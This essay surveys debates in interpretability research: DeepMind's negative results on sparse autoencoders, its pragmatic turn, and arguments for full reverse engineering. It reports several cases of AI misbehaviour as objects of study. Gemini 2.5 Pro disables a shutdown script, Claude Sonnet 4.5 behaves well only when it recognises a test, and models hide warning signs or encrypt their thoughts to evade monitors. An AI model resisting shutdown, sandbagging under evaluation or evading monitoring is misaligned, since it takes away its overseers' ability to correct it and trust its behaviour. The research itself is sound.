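Nanda, who wrote the list of 200 problems for beginners, led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind that Hendrycks thanked. In 2024 the team put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. It stopped prioritizing them in March 2025, after an experiment in which they performed worse than an ordinary probe. By December the team had also given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks and was urging other researchers to start from practical problems.

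### The sparse autoencoders that lost to a probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the experiment in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. Much of the field had invested in sparse autoencoders, but nobody could check their dictionaries against a model's true features, because nobody knew what those features were. The team reasoned that if the method could ever help with something as hard as recognising a deceptive model, it should already let people do something new. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score and that seemed to suit sparse autoencoders. Like Marks, they also wanted to be able to describe the task without mentioning interpretability.

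The DeepMind team chose to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and these counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model was willing to help. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. A detector therefore couldn't succeed just by looking for alarming words or predicting whether the model would refuse.

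The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 more of the same kind. A harder test used 3,850 "out-of-distribution" prompts, which came from other sources and contained tricks absent from the training data. For example, the training prompts included a jailbreak in which the model plays a cocky genius, while the harder test had one in which it plays an evil confidant. A detector that recognises only jailbreaks it has already seen would be of little use, because people keep inventing new ones.

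All the detectors used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small, publicly released Google chat model. The ordinary probe could use every activation in that layer, while the others could use only between one and 50 of the features that a sparse autoencoder found there. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few clean concepts, such as danger or violence, should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

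The ordinary probe instead generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets of familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 0.5. Most probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Those that used a moderate number of features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

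The team also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations to test whether the autoencoders were losing relevant information. This probe could use the whole reconstruction, so the limit on the number of features couldn't explain a lower score. The table shows how far its score fell below that of a probe trained on the original activations.

| Sparse autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
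|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The original autoencoder's loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar kinds of prompts as on new prompts of a familiar kind. Someone who tested only on familiar kinds would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything that mattered.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Early on, the team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which also made the ordinary probe look better than it would have on the uncorrected data. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders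 Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such flaws about as well.

Smith and colleagues weren't sure why their prediction had failed. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder would work poorly. The autoencoders might have missed some relevant concepts, which better training could fix. Or they might represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't favor the real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

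The experiment also couldn't have shown a large advantage for sparse autoencoders, because the ordinary probe left almost no room for improvement. It's good evidence that they were unnecessary for this task, but weak evidence about tasks where nobody knows what to look for. The team called its own results disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. Those results persuaded it only in combination with other groups' disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods.

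Nanda later warned that people would probably be too impressed by the ordinary probe. It detected harmful intentions in the user, which is different from detecting them in the model, and people had so far had little opportunity to invent jailbreaks that would fool it.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but keep using them as a tool. It speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in them, but still wanted some people to study why they fail and how to fix them. Its own members would study other topics, including how training changes a model and how reasoning models work. Around the same time, Google DeepMind was recruiting for a new Applied Interpretability subteam that would use deployed models' internals to make them safer.

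### Giving up on certainty

Two months later Nanda challenged a larger claim, that interpretability is the way to make safeguards against advanced AI highly reliable. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted something like a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

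Nanda had once believed the intuitive argument that a deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. He now thought that interpretability also fell short of the standard this argument set for tests of behaviour, because its tools miss things and nobody has the correct answer to check them against. As in his dialogue with Greenblatt, he saw little prospect of explaining enough of a model to rule deception out. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, belong to the tidy part of a model that researchers can interpret, but he couldn't be sure.

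He recommended using several imperfect safeguards together. A probe that takes little compute could check everything a model does. When it detects a warning sign, it could trigger a check that takes more compute, such as having another model read the first one's written reasoning. The most important requirement is that the safeguards make different mistakes. For example, if two monitors each miss 20% of bad behaviour and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% gets past both, but if they miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. An interpretability tool can therefore be worth having even if it's no more accurate than the alternatives.

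Nanda doubted that any current method would reliably make superintelligent systems safe, although he thought large numbers of AI researchers might one day find a breakthrough. For the powerful systems that would come earlier, interpretability probably wasn't his first choice, and he thought monitoring their written reasoning offered easier gains. Segerie had recommended something similar in 2023.

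In July, Nanda told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he had entered the field hoping to understand everything important that happens in a model. He still thought that had been worth trying, but said it hadn't worked out very well. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw "a high chance this is a medium big deal".

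He also thought interpretability was probably "disproportionately oversubscribed", partly because its puzzles are so attractive and partly because it had better teaching material than newer areas such as AI control, which tries to get useful work out of possibly misaligned AI systems without letting them do harm. He said people with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area. But he thought many people in AI safety exaggerated how easily researchers could move between areas, and said he'd be much less effective in another one himself.

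This is largely what the critics had said in 2023, and it carries some weight coming from Nanda, who had written much of the teaching material. But he didn't think newcomers should avoid the field. He wasn't sure that its expected value had fallen much, because he had become more optimistic about modest projects as he became less optimistic about ambitious ones. He no longer thought it was very productive to do the kind of work that had been popular three years earlier, such as interpreting how a model performs a small algorithmic task.

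### Old disappointments and new opportunities

The team announced its new direction in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now aimed to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, "go well". It planned to work directly on safety problems that suited its skills. It gave two kinds of reason for the change, only one of which was a criticism of how people had worked before.

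The first kind comes from past results. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with significant errors, and the team saw no sign that the errors would go away. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. Models tend to compensate for deleted parts, as GPT-2 Small does with its name movers, which made experiments hard to interpret. Researchers had made some progress on building networks that are understandable from the start, but nothing suggested that these would become cheap enough for leading models. The useful results, such as signs that models plan ahead, had all come from a very incomplete understanding of the models.

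The second kind of reason comes from changes in the models. By 2025 they showed behaviour that safety researchers had previously only been able to speculate about, such as cheating on tasks and recognising when they were being tested. Interpretability researchers could also now help with such problems in real systems. For example, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested.

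The same changes made older methods less useful. Circuit analysis usually studies a single run of the network, but a reasoning model may run thousands of times before it answers. Each piece of text it generates affects what comes next, and it picks each piece partly at random, so repeating the process can produce a completely different chain of reasoning.

Newcomers in 2022 couldn't have studied why a reasoning model resists shutdown, because no such model existed, but they could have compared their methods with simple alternatives such as probes and prompts, which were already available. The disappointing results therefore support the critics' complaints about how people measured progress. The new opportunities justify choosing different projects now, but they don't show that anyone chose badly at the time.

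The team thought its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to be having an impact. This is harder for outsiders to judge, because the best examples were recent and the team had selected them itself.

### How the method works

A project starts from what the team calls a "North Star", a goal that would bring people closer to being ready for AGI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Nobody can work on future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, something measurable that they can do with today's models. They check the task by asking whether success would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

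The proxy task can be a standard benchmark or a falsifiable prediction that isn't phrased only in terms of the researchers' own tools. Suppose researchers have found a feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested. Showing that the feature influences the model is weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector built from prompts about tests makes the model more likely to commit blackmail.

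In a *focused* project, researchers choose the task near the beginning. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised through MATS, started with the problem that a capable model might notice hints in its training data that it is in training, and developers may be unable to remove those hints. In their proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they found they could remove the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. Their method could, for example, stop a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour from misbehaving more generally.

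In an *exploratory* project, researchers start from curiosity and choose a task later. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the original model it was trained from. The two made similar predictions most of the time, but differed strongly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When given the "Wait", the original model could also reconsider its work fairly well. Venhoff and Arcuschin concluded that reasoning training mostly taught the model *when* to use abilities it already had. To test this, they let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

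The main danger of exploration is that people spend months on something that never produces useful results. The team therefore sets a time limit, aiming to learn within two weeks whether an idea is promising. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task that could confirm what they've found. If they can't find one, they can extend the time limit once, or try another approach or another problem. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda justified the limit by saying that most research ideas are not fruitful, so people need something that helps them "fail fast". The team accepts that some work, such as designing a new kind of network, takes longer.

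The team often gives early-stage researchers slightly different advice, suggesting that they choose a promising setting and a provisional task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to change the task. This gives them some direction while they develop the judgement that free exploration requires. The team used the same approach when it searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour. It found some awareness of being tested, as well as apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The work had been much less productive before the team had a goal.

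In every kind of project, researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and using probes or steering vectors. They can also write the beginning of the model's answer, for instance "My secret plan is", and see how it continues. They should move on to complicated methods only when these fail, even if they chose the problem because they expected it to need a complicated one.

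### Why a model resisted being shut down

The team demonstrated this advice most clearly in its study of a behaviour that seemed alarming. A model has to solve a series of maths problems on a computer, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it learns that the computer will shut down when it requests the next problem. It can also see the shutdown script, and sometimes it disables the script so that it can continue. Some models did this even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down".

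This could mean that the model was trying to protect itself. The team's guiding goal was to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is, and this was a convenient case to practise on. Nanda thought the danger might be real, while his manager had always found the example boring. The model they studied, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was large, and complicated internal methods would have taken a lot of resources, so Sen Rajamanoharan began by reading its reasoning.

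The model's written reasoning was mostly about the task. It concluded that it should prevent the shutdown because it had been told to solve all the problems and couldn't if the computer shut down. In some cases its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown script was the real puzzle, since the maths was so easy. Rajamanoharan hypothesised that the instructions conflicted and the model was guessing which mattered more. Nanda compared this with a coding assistant that postpones an update for half an hour because it has nearly finished its work.

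Written reasoning can be misleading, as Nanda knew from a study he had worked on. Models in that study sometimes gave inconsistent answers when researchers swapped the order of two items in a question, and justified them with reasons that never mentioned the order. So the team tested the hypothesis by changing the prompt:

- When the prompt said that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, the model always complied.
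- When it said that another model would take over and finish the work, the resistance also disappeared.
- In a third version, the prompt said that after the task the team would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one, and asked the model to let this happen. It did.

The third result is the most informative because a goal of self-preservation would have given Gemini more reason to interfere than before, whereas a goal of only finishing its task would have given it none. The experiment shows that the original behaviour can be explained without a self-preservation goal. It doesn't prove that Gemini has no such goal, since the model might simply obey sufficiently clear instructions.

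The team stopped there, having used no interpretability tools beyond reading and prompting. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques". The explanation may not hold for every model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave it priority. Nanda's team couldn't examine those models, but speculated that training on programming had made them treat the script as another puzzle.

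Nanda pointed out that anyone could do this kind of research on a good open model without working at a large company. That is encouraging for newcomers, but the study is a weak argument for learning interpretability first. The team thought it had contributed a habit of testing competing explanations, and admitted that other researchers have this habit too. It no longer believed that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

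The team had also widened its definition of its work. It used to include only work that used a model's internals to understand the model, and now includes any work that uses internals or aims to understand the model. The team said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but considered the name unimportant. Part of the change was therefore a move into the kinds of safety work that Segerie had wanted interpretability researchers to consider.

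### What the team wants to study next

Google DeepMind's companion post on research areas, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, expands the shutdown study into a larger programme. If a model puts a security flaw into important code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or made a mistake. Scheming would justify a serious response, and the developers would need strong evidence to convince others. The team considers interpretability poor at giving complete or precise answers, but thinks it suits this job because researchers only have to explain one incident. Greenblatt had also expected that incriminating a model would be easier than proving it safe.

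The team also wants better probes for monitoring, since probes use so little compute that they can run all the time. Other proposals include comparing a model before and after safety training to see what the training changed, and using AI agents to do some of the interpretability research. The team is more cautious about using a model's internals to influence training, because companies would have to change their training systems considerably and researchers would have to get better results than they could by simply improving the data.

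The team thinks the field has badly neglected reasoning models. It supervised research on a method that measures how important a sentence is to a model's written reasoning. Researchers have the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer much more often when the sentence is included, the sentence probably mattered. Researchers can then examine the important steps more closely, perhaps with older interpretability tools.

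### What the team regrets

The team mainly regrets how it measured its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It judged each new design by how accurately the design reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. A smaller error looked like progress, but nobody could say how small it had to be or what reducing it would let people do. In December 2025 the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and had progressed much more slowly than it could have by measuring success on proxy tasks.

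The Google DeepMind team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make any activation understandable. It learned little about whether this was possible in the first six months after a 2023 Anthropic paper popularised the method. It learned far more from later tests on practical tasks, and doubted that it could have confidently deprioritised the research without them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since given another reason to distrust reconstruction as a measure of success, by showing on artificial data that a method can reconstruct well without finding the true features.

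The team thought the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more by working on safety-related tasks with modern models. It explicitly denied claiming that ambitious reverse engineering was useless or should stop, and it couldn't rule out that more time and investment would make that approach work. It wanted researchers who continued with reverse engineering to show that their explanations helped with tasks too. It still considered sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

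Members of the DeepMind team disagreed about how much purely curiosity-driven work the field needs, but agreed that some researchers should do it. They believed that too many already did, because such work appeals to the people who become researchers. They gave no count to support this, and admitted that they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular was overcrowded. Their advice about what the next researcher should work on is therefore less certain.

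### When a proxy stops being useful

The team warned that its own method was vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people try hard to improve their score on it. For example, a lie detector that only flags cases where a model openly writes that it should lie could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore advised researchers to keep asking how success on the task could differ from what they want, to test their methods on other kinds of data, and to change the task when it no longer tracks the North Star.

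Sometimes no good proxy exists yet. Future models may reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would make it very important to detect deception in those numbers. But the team didn't know what such models would look like, and thought it was usually better to wait than to optimise for a poor proxy. This advice is sensible, but it limits the method, because a problem that will matter a great deal in five years may have no useful proxy task today. Researchers who wait for one will leave the early work to people willing to explore without it.

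### Who else changed direction

Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a similar way but relies less on tasks. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a final result but is wary of focusing on them during the research. Christina Lu, whom he supervised, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. Her team explored for a month or two without a clear goal before it found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. The team then had something to test, such as whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team thought the project might have gone nowhere if Lu's group had insisted on a task from the start.

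It attributed Lindsey's success partly to his good judgement and partly to his access to new models that almost nobody had examined, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. It said few of its readers were likely to have the same advantages. A newcomer working on a public model needs a time limit more than Lindsey does.

Views at Anthropic differed. One of the researchers behind its exercise in finding hidden objectives said in 2025 that he, too, had come to think interpretability was less important, after seeing simple methods do well on tasks meant to show the value of sparse autoencoders. Amodei, however, had argued for moving faster towards the complete "MRI scan" that Nanda considered unrealistic.

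Three weeks after announcing its new direction, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its earlier public collection of sparse autoencoders. The release was consistent with the decision in March to keep them as a tool. Within days of the December announcement, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied with a personal case for continuing to pursue the ambitious goal.

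## The case for curiosity-driven science and full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who replied, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people should keep trying to understand everything a neural network does, and should measure strictly how close they are. Four days later, David Bau argued in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that some researchers should pursue deep questions about AI even if the answers have no practical use. A reader can easily accept one argument and reject the other, because Bau was defending a way of choosing questions rather than Gao's goal of explaining a whole network.

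### Galileo and the glassmakers

Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, responded to DeepMind's new direction at a NeurIPS workshop with a story about Murano, the island where Venice made its glass. By 1600 its artisans were grinding fine glass into spectacles, an urgent, useful trade that Bau compared to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. A year later Galileo made his own from Murano glass, raised the magnification from three times to twenty, and showed Venetian senators ships fifty miles away. They doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and saw that Jupiter has moons.

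Bau's own lab has three aims. One is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, and he expects the pragmatic turn to produce more of this work. Another, which he considers the most important, is to help people learn from AI systems, so that they still understand the world when machines do much of the thinking. He cites Lisa Schut's research on teaching people things that AI systems have learned and no human knew. The third is the scientific aim he set out to defend, which is to use AI systems to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are. For most of history humans were the only example of rational thought, and now researchers have another that they can take apart.

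Only the scientific aim needs no practical purpose, so Bau was arguing for keeping some of this work, not for organising the whole field around it. A reader called Davi also thought the story made Galileo sound idly curious. Davi wrote that Galileo had struggled for years with the great scientific questions of his time and turned his telescope to the sky hoping to answer them. Bau agreed, rewrote a paragraph to mention Copernicus, and said he hadn't meant that people should spend their days on "idle random musings".

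This correction narrows the argument considerably. Galileo already cared about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, which was in dispute, and moons circling another planet were evidence about it. A beginner who studies a neuron because its activations look striking usually has no such dispute in mind. Galileo could also build a good telescope only because other people had spent years making spectacles to sell, which gives DeepMind's side some support.

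### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Ngo had also used Galileo as an example in his 2023 reply to Segerie. He said Galileo couldn't have justified astronomy by its practical uses, and nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought safety researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little looking for questions they could investigate now. Three months earlier, Olah had similarly argued in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that a field without settled foundations gains more from researchers who follow their own taste, including their sense of beauty, than from explicit reasoning backwards from safety goals.

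Segerie answered that Ngo's argument proved too much, and that people can only judge a line of research by examining its details. Taken alone, the argument would indeed justify almost anything. Ngo then said he would look for deep problems, fascinating phenomena and, above all, rapid feedback from reality. He thought interpretability had all three.

Othello-GPT, the model that learned the board position from lists of moves, may be an example of what he had in mind. Another commenter had suggested that anyone who wants a principled theory of deep learning should work on one directly, and gave the neural tangent kernel as an example. This is a mathematical theory of very wide networks in which training hardly changes what the individual neurons respond to. Neurons that detect the state of an Othello board would be extremely rare in a network with random weights, so if training hardly changed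 the neurons, they should be rare in a trained network too. Yet a probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and the commenters agreed that the theory can't explain this. Exploration had therefore found something that a better theory of deep learning must explain, although nobody in the discussion claimed that it had made a model safer.

Ngo made the argument again in 2025, in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He expected thinking about impact and comparative advantage to steer people away from important science.

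People remember examples like Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Newton also spent years on alchemy, but nobody cites that as a reason to follow one's curiosity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one exploratory project in 100 produces a breakthrough worth 1,000 units of good and the others produce nothing. The average is 10 units, which is better than a practical project that reliably produces 5. If only one project in 1,000 succeeds, the average falls to 1 and the practical project is better. Historians would write about the same kind of breakthrough in both cases, so a newcomer can't use Newton and Darwin to judge which case is closer to the truth.

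DeepMind's team granted that basic science might produce the most important insights and that its own time limits might make it miss some of them, but replied that persevering with a great idea is easier than working out which ideas are great. Ngo is closer than he sounds to the team's view that too many people already follow their curiosity, because he had agreed with Segerie about junior researchers in 2023. His argument gives a field good reason to keep some people who can't say what their work is for, but it gives any particular beginner little reason to become one of them.

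Taste can mislead experienced researchers too. Olah admitted that he and some colleagues disliked the idea of letting AI systems do interpretability work, much as some mathematicians dislike a proof that only a computer can check. He also had a safety concern, that people would have to trust one AI system to audit another, and he said he would gladly accept automation if it proved the best approach. But a less self-aware researcher might reject a useful method because it isn't beautiful.

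### Whether curiosity makes AI safer

Another commenter on DeepMind's announcement pointed out that curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger that safety researchers are now trying to reduce. The commenter's own work had mostly come from curiosity, but they suspected they had been lucky. Even some of their interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good. They hesitated to encourage others to follow their curiosity, including people already in AI safety.

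Ngo replied that early AI researchers really were trying to understand cognition. In his account, deep learning put that attempt on hold so that the field could improve scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it's easy to find such explanations in hindsight. Even if he is right about the history, good science can have bad uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives another example of a discovery that improved performance, register tokens in image transformers. A newcomer can't assume that a discovery about neural networks will mainly help safety, though none of this shows that interpretability has been harmful on balance, and Segerie later concluded that it hadn't made models much more capable.

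Ngo's broader complaint, which he said was mostly not about DeepMind's team, was that much of the safety field had stopped trying to make models more aligned and was instead producing evidence to persuade politicians. He was also sceptical of what he called engineering, in which people build safeguards without understanding why they should work. He wanted more science, meaning research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a safeguard will succeed. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would start as engineering and drift towards persuasion. For instance, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could end up mainly supplying evidence for company leaders.

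Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thought that AI control, the interpretability of reasoning models and the monitoring of written reasoning could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand. He also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" included a great deal of what most people would call science.

Ngo accepted that such work might reduce the risk, but said this would mean "getting lucky" and that the work could easily backfire. Agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) and mechanistic interpretability seemed to him almost the only robustly good parts of AI safety. Shah thought every part of the field, including the scientific part, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, although he agreed that science was less likely to.

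Shah's best argument started from Ngo's estimate that the chance of disaster was below 50%. If the outcome is uncertain and depends on many things, Shah argued, there should be many ways to improve it a little, and ordinary engineering should find some of them. It would be odd if only deep understanding helped. Ngo could answer that people are bad at telling which small steps are improvements. Shah had mentioned this possibility himself but thought few people held such a strong version of it. Without some reason to accept that strong version, Ngo's view supports adding scientific work to the field more than it supports replacing incremental work.

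### Curiosity first and a task at the end

The approach of Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic partly satisfies both sides. The researchers start with a question or a strange behaviour and try every method that might explain it, including features, probes, steering vectors and writing the start of the model's answer. They save practical tasks for a final check.

Their best-known success came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and in a test it would deliberately choose the most ethical action. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the vector may also have contained concepts related to misalignment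 and so caused the bad behaviour itself, though DeepMind's team doubts this. The 8% gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

This is better evidence for Lindsey's method than for curiosity in general, because his team was investigating a behaviour that was spoiling the company's safety tests. A project on what models know about named people and things is closer to pure exploration. Researchers using sparse autoencoders found that a model has features that indicate whether it knows any facts about the person or thing in a question. Steering with these features affected whether the model said "I don't know". Many steering vectors would disturb such answers, but the researchers had found these features without using refusals in their search, so the connection was less likely to be a coincidence.

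DeepMind's team still thought the project mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about hallucination. The discovery was real, but its main use so far has been to show other researchers how to make more. Much of the best exploratory work may be useful only in this indirect way, which makes its value hard for outsiders to judge.

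### The case for understanding everything

A separate argument for the ambitious goal starts from how easily researchers can fool themselves. Olah gives the example of an image model with a layer that detects dogs' heads and, just before it, a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained to find dog heads in the earlier layer will succeed because those parts predict a head, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer already has a feature for dog heads. Olah wanted to establish small facts about circuits so firmly that people could check any larger claim against them.

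Olah hoped that a complete list of a model's features might eventually support a claim such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing can't, because it shows only what a model does in the situations people try. With a complete list, researchers might be able to reason about everything the model could do. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

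In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons for pursuing it anyway. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages, each of which gives a little information that may be misleading. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state directly, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks seeing a model's internal state would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if the model were scheming.

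His other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. If people know why a safeguard works, they have a better idea of which changes would break it. DeepMind's team doubted that this favours the ambitious approach, because many of the field's findings don't apply to new kinds of model and it's hard to tell in advance which will. It thought researchers with this worry should work on topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as superposition. This advice is useful for newcomers because a catalogue of one model's circuits may become obsolete when the model is replaced.

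Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature will be active, replacing the real activations with those predictions, and checking whether the model still works. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The strictest measures Gao can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker measures and try to work toward stricter ones. He admits this creates an incentive problem, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than the last one, and few people want to publish such a result.

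These tests require an explanation, so they come much closer to measuring understanding than reconstruction error, which DeepMind's team regretted relying on in 2024. But as with reconstruction error, nobody knows how good a score would have to be before the explanation made an AI system safer.

### Circuits in networks made mostly of zeros

The main evidence that the goal has become more realistic comes from OpenAI. In an ordinary network almost every weight is nonzero, so a neuron may affect thousands of others, and the same weight may contribute to many circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest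 models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could without performance falling below a set level, replacing each removed part with its average activation over the training data. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, the model did very badly on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

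The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes. By contrast, the 2022 circuit for predicting whether Mary or John received the drink used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out a large part of the network.

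Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It has to work out whether the list is inside another list, and does so by averaging. In simplified form, the model computes

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

where $n$ is the number of pieces of text so far and $o_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ opens a bracket and 0 otherwise. If $d$ is above a threshold, the model writes two closing brackets.

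Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text give 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 pieces, the same two brackets give only 0.05, so the model should treat the nested list as a simple one. When the researchers tested longer lists, the model made this mistake. So did ordinary models of similar ability, though the researchers had worked out the mechanism only in a sparse model.

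This meets Casper's demand that an explanation let people predict how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. His complaint about toy tasks still applies, because a person could write a short program to do what any of the circuits described here does. The team explained only three circuits by hand, which it chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The 16-fold reduction is stronger evidence because it is an average over all 20 tasks, not a result from hand-picked examples.

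Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match leading models. Making a model sparser reduces its ability. A larger model can recover some of the loss, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have preliminary results from training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable copy of the ordinary one.

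Gao also admitted that a neuron or connection picked at random from a sparse model is usually much harder to understand than one from the circuits his team had isolated. Later work gives some grounds for optimism. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. Researchers would still have to show that these explanations together explain what the whole model does.

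### Why the goal may be out of reach

The first commenter on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, it faces Hendrycks and Hiscott's earlier objection that nobody can keep so much detail in mind. The commenter argued that looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't be enough, because to be certain of the answer, the person would also need to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it, which would again require keeping all the detail in mind. If Gao settled for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter couldn't see why he should call his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic.

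This is a strong objection to the idea that researchers might one day reach full understanding. It is a weaker objection to Gao's research programme, because a better explanation can score higher on his measures even if nobody ever reaches a complete one. The commenter liked most of the individual projects, thought many of them were more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different AI systems, and wanted the field to keep them.

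Another commenter gave a better reason for continuing than the hope of completeness. Many practical safety methods find a warning sign and then try to reduce it, which raises Hubinger's worry that a model will learn to hide the sign. The commenter expected every such method to reach a limit, and hoped that people who understood the cause of a problem could fix that cause. A third person thought an advanced AI might even encrypt its thoughts, leaving no warning sign to find.

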